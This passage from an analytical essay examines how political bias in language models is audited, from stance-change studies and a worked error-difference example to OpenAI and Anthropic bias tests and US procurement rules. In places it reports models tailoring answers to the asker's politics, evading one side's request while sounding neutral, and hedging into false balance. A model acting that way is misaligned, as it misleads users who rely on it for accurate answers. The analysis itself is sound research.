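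Current models may change their stances less easily than those 12, most of which were small and several of which date from 2023. Alali and colleagues found that a one-sentence opposing argument reversed 45 of 216 stances, or about a fifth. Mistral 7B changed its position on 14 of the 24 issues, GPT-5 on three and Grok-3-mini on one. A longer exchange might have reversed more.

GPT-5 was also tested in the study by Törnberg and Schimmel, where the share of items on which its answers were closer to Democrats' fell to about 15 percent when the asker was conservative. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-5 seems to respond more to who is asking than to a brief reason for thinking it is wrong, whereas a conviction based on argument would normally respond more to the reason.

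Pressure to choose a side doesn't seem to change which side a model chooses. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, each scenario pushed the model toward a decision over four stages. The model's commitment to a position averaged 4.5 on a five-point scale during the role-plays, compared with 3.1 in response to direct questions. But its average political score moved by 0.6 points out of 200 between the first stage and the last.

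Some audits deal with unstable answers by excluding them. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked for each model's stance in seven ways. They kept only the posts on which the answers were reasonably consistent. This shows more clearly what a model reliably supports. For example, they found that most models supported posts by Ukrainian politicians and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. But readers also need to know how many posts were dropped, because a model that answers consistently on a tenth of the posts is very different from one that does so on all of them.

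Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. A person who reconsiders a tax policy after hearing a good argument isn't pretending, and calling the original stance "performative" assumes too much. The standard is stricter for politicized facts, where a model that knows the answer should change it only in response to evidence.

### What a claim of bias has to specify

"This model leans left" is incomplete without the instrument, the asker, the persona and the kind of question.

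A questionnaire's results depend on which questions it asks as well as on their format. Törnberg and Schimmel's models were closer to Democrats on about 60 percent of all the Pew questions and about three quarters of the most divisive ones, so choosing more divisive questions can raise the reported figure by about 15 points. The results also depend on the reference point, because a Swiss centrist, an American centrist and the zero point of a test written in 2001 are three different standards of neutrality.

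An audit should vary who is asking. Results for a progressive, a conservative and several people with no stated politics would show both a model's default stance and how much that stance changes with the asker. Two models with the same default score could respond very differently to conservative users.

Auditors also need to state which persona the model was using, because persona can affect the score more than anything else. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis with no persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. A company that adds its own system prompt is deploying a configuration that the default audit didn't test.

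Finally, an audit should separate facts from values. The Political Compass mixes value judgments, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", with factual claims, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", which is false. Törnberg and Schimmel classed the astrology item as non-political, but in Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction it still counts toward a respondent's coordinates.

If a model gives conservatives and progressives different answers to a factual question, it may have told one of them something it knew to be false, which can't happen on a pure question of value. The fall of 28 to 62 points combines both kinds of question, so we can't tell from it how often, if ever, the models switched from a correct factual answer to an incorrect one when a conservative asked. Timoneda's results on climate change suggest that the number could be small for some models, since five of six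 systems kept to the consensus whoever was asking. To find out, researchers would have to score the factual items separately, comparing the answers with the evidence instead of with the parties' positions.

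## When an accurate answer is counted as political bias

If an audit compares a model's factual answers with the parties' positions, an accurate model can look partisan. This happens whenever the true answers to the chosen questions match one party's professed beliefs more often than the other's.

### Twenty facts and four models

Suppose an audit covers 20 politicized factual questions. The left and the right give opposite answers to each, with the left correct on 12 and the right on 8. The table shows invented results for four models.

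| Model | Errors on the 12 facts the left has right | Errors on the 8 facts the right has right | Answers that agree with the left | Error difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Careless | 3 | 2 | 55% | 0 |
| Favors the left | 0 | 4 | 80% | +50 points |
| Favors the right | 2 | 0 | 50% | −17 points |

The error difference is E_R − E_L, where E_R is the model's error rate on facts the right is correct about and E_L is its error rate on facts the left is correct about. A positive difference means the model's mistakes favor the left.

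If we measure only agreement, the accurate model appears to lean left and the model that favors the right appears perfectly neutral. The second model reaches 50 percent agreement because it denies two true statements.

If s is the share of facts that the left has right, the agreement score is:

agreement with the left = s(1 − E_L) + (1 − s)E_R

An accurate model makes no errors, so its agreement score equals s, which depends only on the auditor's choice of questions. If the auditor switched to a set in which the left was correct about 5 facts and the right about 15, the model's score would drop from 60 to 25 percent, while its error difference would stay at zero.

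An auditor can also fix the problem by using equal numbers of facts for each side. When s is one half, the agreement score equals 0.5 + (E_R − E_L)/2, so it contains the same information as the error difference. Balancing the set doesn't imply that each side is right equally often in general. Nobody has a complete list of politicized facts to sample from, so the claim that "the facts favor the left" depends partly on who chose the facts.

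The error difference is also an imperfect measure. If the facts that the political right gets correct are more obscure than those the left gets correct, a model with no political leaning will make more errors on them. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing each politicized fact with an uncontroversial one of similar obscurity.

Small sets of facts are also unreliable. For a model that gets 10 percent of facts wrong on both sides, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 points with 12 facts on one side and 8 on the other, and 3 points with 200 on each side. The error difference also doesn't show whether the model knew the answers it got wrong, so honesty needs a separate score.

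### Slanted answers with no factual errors

A model can have an error difference of zero and still slant its answers. Suppose a user asks how a country could cut emissions from electricity, and the model recommends wind and solar power without mentioning nuclear. If asked directly, the same model correctly answers that nuclear plants emit little carbon dioxide. Neither answer contains a mistake, but the first leaves out an option that conservatives often favor.

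Tone can have a similar effect. Adding "as every informed person knows" to "human activity is the main cause of recent warming" doesn't change the claim about the climate, but it insults anyone who doubts it.

Auditors could measure omissions by asking a model open questions and counting the relevant facts it gives for each side. But a fair answer doesn't have to give the same number for each, because some facts matter more than others. Somebody has to judge how much each fact matters, and that judgment is harder to check than whether the fact is true.

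### Rewarding a model for truth

Developers often use a *reward model* to score a chatbot's possible answers, then train the chatbot to favor the ones that score well. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained only to prefer true statements would be politically neutral.

They used four sets of true and false statements: answers to questions that often draw false answers, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. On each set, they trained reward models from three sizes of the open model Pythia, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The 12 reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

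In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations. The first was political content in the training data. They found it in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and removed it before training the models.

The second possible explanation was writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model might penalize the word instead of the falsehood. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset. For the other three datasets, the simpler model's results had no clear relationship to those of the larger models.

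A third explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more accurate, but this can't fully explain the result because many of the pairs express values. For example, one pair consists of the statements that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion and that abortion should be illegal, which can't be ranked by factual accuracy.

The results by topic also count against the idea that accuracy about politicized facts produced the lean. When we combine the coefficients that Fulay and colleagues published, the truth-trained models favored left-leaning statements by about 0.23 points on labor unions and 0.07 on climate change, and favored right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. If accuracy had produced the lean, we would expect a larger gap on climate change, although many of the climate statements may have been about policy rather than facts. Climate change did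 have one of the largest gaps in three existing reward models the researchers tested, but those models had learned from human preferences, not truth labels.

GPT-3.5 may also have made the left-leaning statements easier to agree with. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens, while the right-leaning one is that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The second is a much more sweeping claim. The researchers checked that the statements fit their assigned sides, but that doesn't make them equally moderate.

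Alternatively, Pythia may have already learned to associate authoritative writing with left-leaning positions, and training on true statements may have strengthened the association. Training the same models with the true and false labels shuffled would be a useful control. If the lean remained, learning to prefer truth could not be the cause.

Kozlowski and colleagues' truth probes showed a similar lean on partisan claims, which had no truth labels either. The two studies suggest that a measure built from uncontroversial facts can pick up a political lean, but they don't suggest that an accurate model has to lean left.

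### How OpenAI and Anthropic define bias

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways that range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
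- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Under these definitions, dismissing a user's view counts as bias only when it goes "beyond factual disagreement", and one-sided coverage counts only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A model can therefore tell a climate skeptic that humans are causing global warming without losing points, if the grader agrees that the question is settled.

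OpenAI based its scoring instructions on example answers written to follow its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Spec's principle "Seeking the Truth Together" commits the company to keeping ChatGPT objective by default while leaving the user in control. OpenAI also says that the settings users can adjust, such as tone, don't change the facts.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models, and emotionally charged liberal questions affected the models' objectivity the most. None of the five categories measures whether an answer is true, so a model that gave everyone the same false answer in a neutral tone could get a good score.

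Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make opposing requests on the same topic, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about the Republican equivalent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness at 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66.

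As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92 percent of the pairs they both judged, compared with 85 percent agreement between human raters in a similar test. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A pair could therefore count as even-handed even when the model evaded one side's request.

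Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and offer multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". But Anthropic's even-handedness score is based on comparing a model's replies to two opposing requests with each other, not with the evidence. Suppose one user asks what research supports a human cause of recent warming, and another asks what research supports a natural cause. An honest model would give the second user a weaker case, because there is less evidence for it, and might lose points. How often this happens depends on how many of the 150 topics tested involve settled facts.

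A character trait that Anthropic has used in training creates a similar tension. It encourages Claude to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". On abortion, Claude can do this by describing both positions. But a reader who thinks of climate science as left-wing might identify Claude as liberal just for correctly naming the cause of global warming.

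A third approach is to ask users whether an answer seems slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean in popular models. Perceptions matter if developers want people on all sides to trust their models, but perceived slant can't show whether the answers were wrong.

| Measure | What counts as bias | When a correct answer about warming could count as bias |
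| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test | Five kinds of slanted or evasive reply | The grader treats the cause of warming as open |
| Anthropic's test | Unequal replies to opposing requests | The reply to the skeptic offers weaker evidence |
| Users' perceptions | An answer that seems slanted to readers | Readers associate climate science with the left |
| Error difference | More errors on facts that one side has right | The answer key is wrong |

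### What the US government requires

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against what it calls "woke AI". That campaign's main legal instrument is the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It applies to models that federal agencies buy, not to everything developers sell, and sets two conditions:

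- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

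The two conditions are compatible as long as nobody treats a true statement as a partisan judgment. On politicized facts, people often do.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their policies. Vendors have to supply basic documents, such as the model's usage policy and a summary of its training and test results. They also have to give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts, and for the instructions that tell a model how to respond when information is incomplete or open to interpretation. The memo doesn't set a passing score or name anyone to decide which facts are settled. It expires in December 2027 unless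 the budget office extends it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo mainly requires vendors to disclose information and doesn't ban any particular model. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further in a draft contract clause in June 2026. The clause would have required contractors to "ensure" that their models complied with both principles (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA could have tested the models at any time with its own benchmarks, and would have had to reveal the benchmarks only if it penalized a contractor for bias.

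The final version is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and instead requires "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers. The government can still test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

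The executive order is still in force, so other agencies can use stricter terms. An October 20 memo reminds military buyers that compliance with both principles is mandatory and gives them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Who decides what is settled

The argument for the rules is that developers already make political choices when they train models, and a government buyer is entitled to know about those choices and to refuse models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. The executive order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. This is a strong example because no one disputed the history. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality condition by disclosing ideological judgments instead of removing them.

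Critics worry about how officials will use the power to call something ideological. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a label for whatever the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even the milder duty to prioritize accuracy leaves some room for political pressure on vendors, though much less than the earlier drafts did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

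The order's definitions give these critics some support. Its examples of DEI in AI include suppressing facts about race or sex, which is a failure of accuracy, but also "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Those concepts combine value judgments with empirical claims. For example, researchers can test whether employers respond differently to identical résumés with different names. An official who treats the whole subject as ideology could penalize a model for accurately reporting the results.

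Developers face the same problem on a different scale. OpenAI's grading depends on a judgment about which questions have more than one legitimate viewpoint, and the company wrote the example answers behind the grader's instructions. A company can build its staff's shared assumptions into the grading, much as a government that decides which answers count as correct can favor its own party.

Giving each party a veto over the answer key wouldn't work either, because each could remove any inconvenient fact by objecting to it. A better rule would be to publish every item with its evidence, set the standard for "settled" before testing any model, and require objections to cite evidence. Auditors could then report the error difference with and without the items that drew serious objections, so readers could see how much the result depended on them.

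A vendor that doesn't know which answers an official will consider ideological has a reason to hedge on all of them. The result can be *false balance*, in which a model presents a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. For example, a model that tells users "experts disagree" about the cause of recent warming misinforms them, even if the answer sounds neutral. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty applies where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, so it doesn't justify that answer.

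The opposite mistake is false certainty, such as giving one confident figure for how much a carbon tax would slow economic growth. An audit can test for both mistakes by including both settled and disputed questions. It should count "both sides have a point" as an error on a settled question and a single confident answer as an error on a disputed one.

In the 20-fact example, suppose a model hedges on 6 of the 12 facts that the left has right and answers everything else correctly. Its error difference is zero if hedges don't count as errors. Counting them makes the difference −50 points, which shows that the model avoids true answers mainly when they favor the left.
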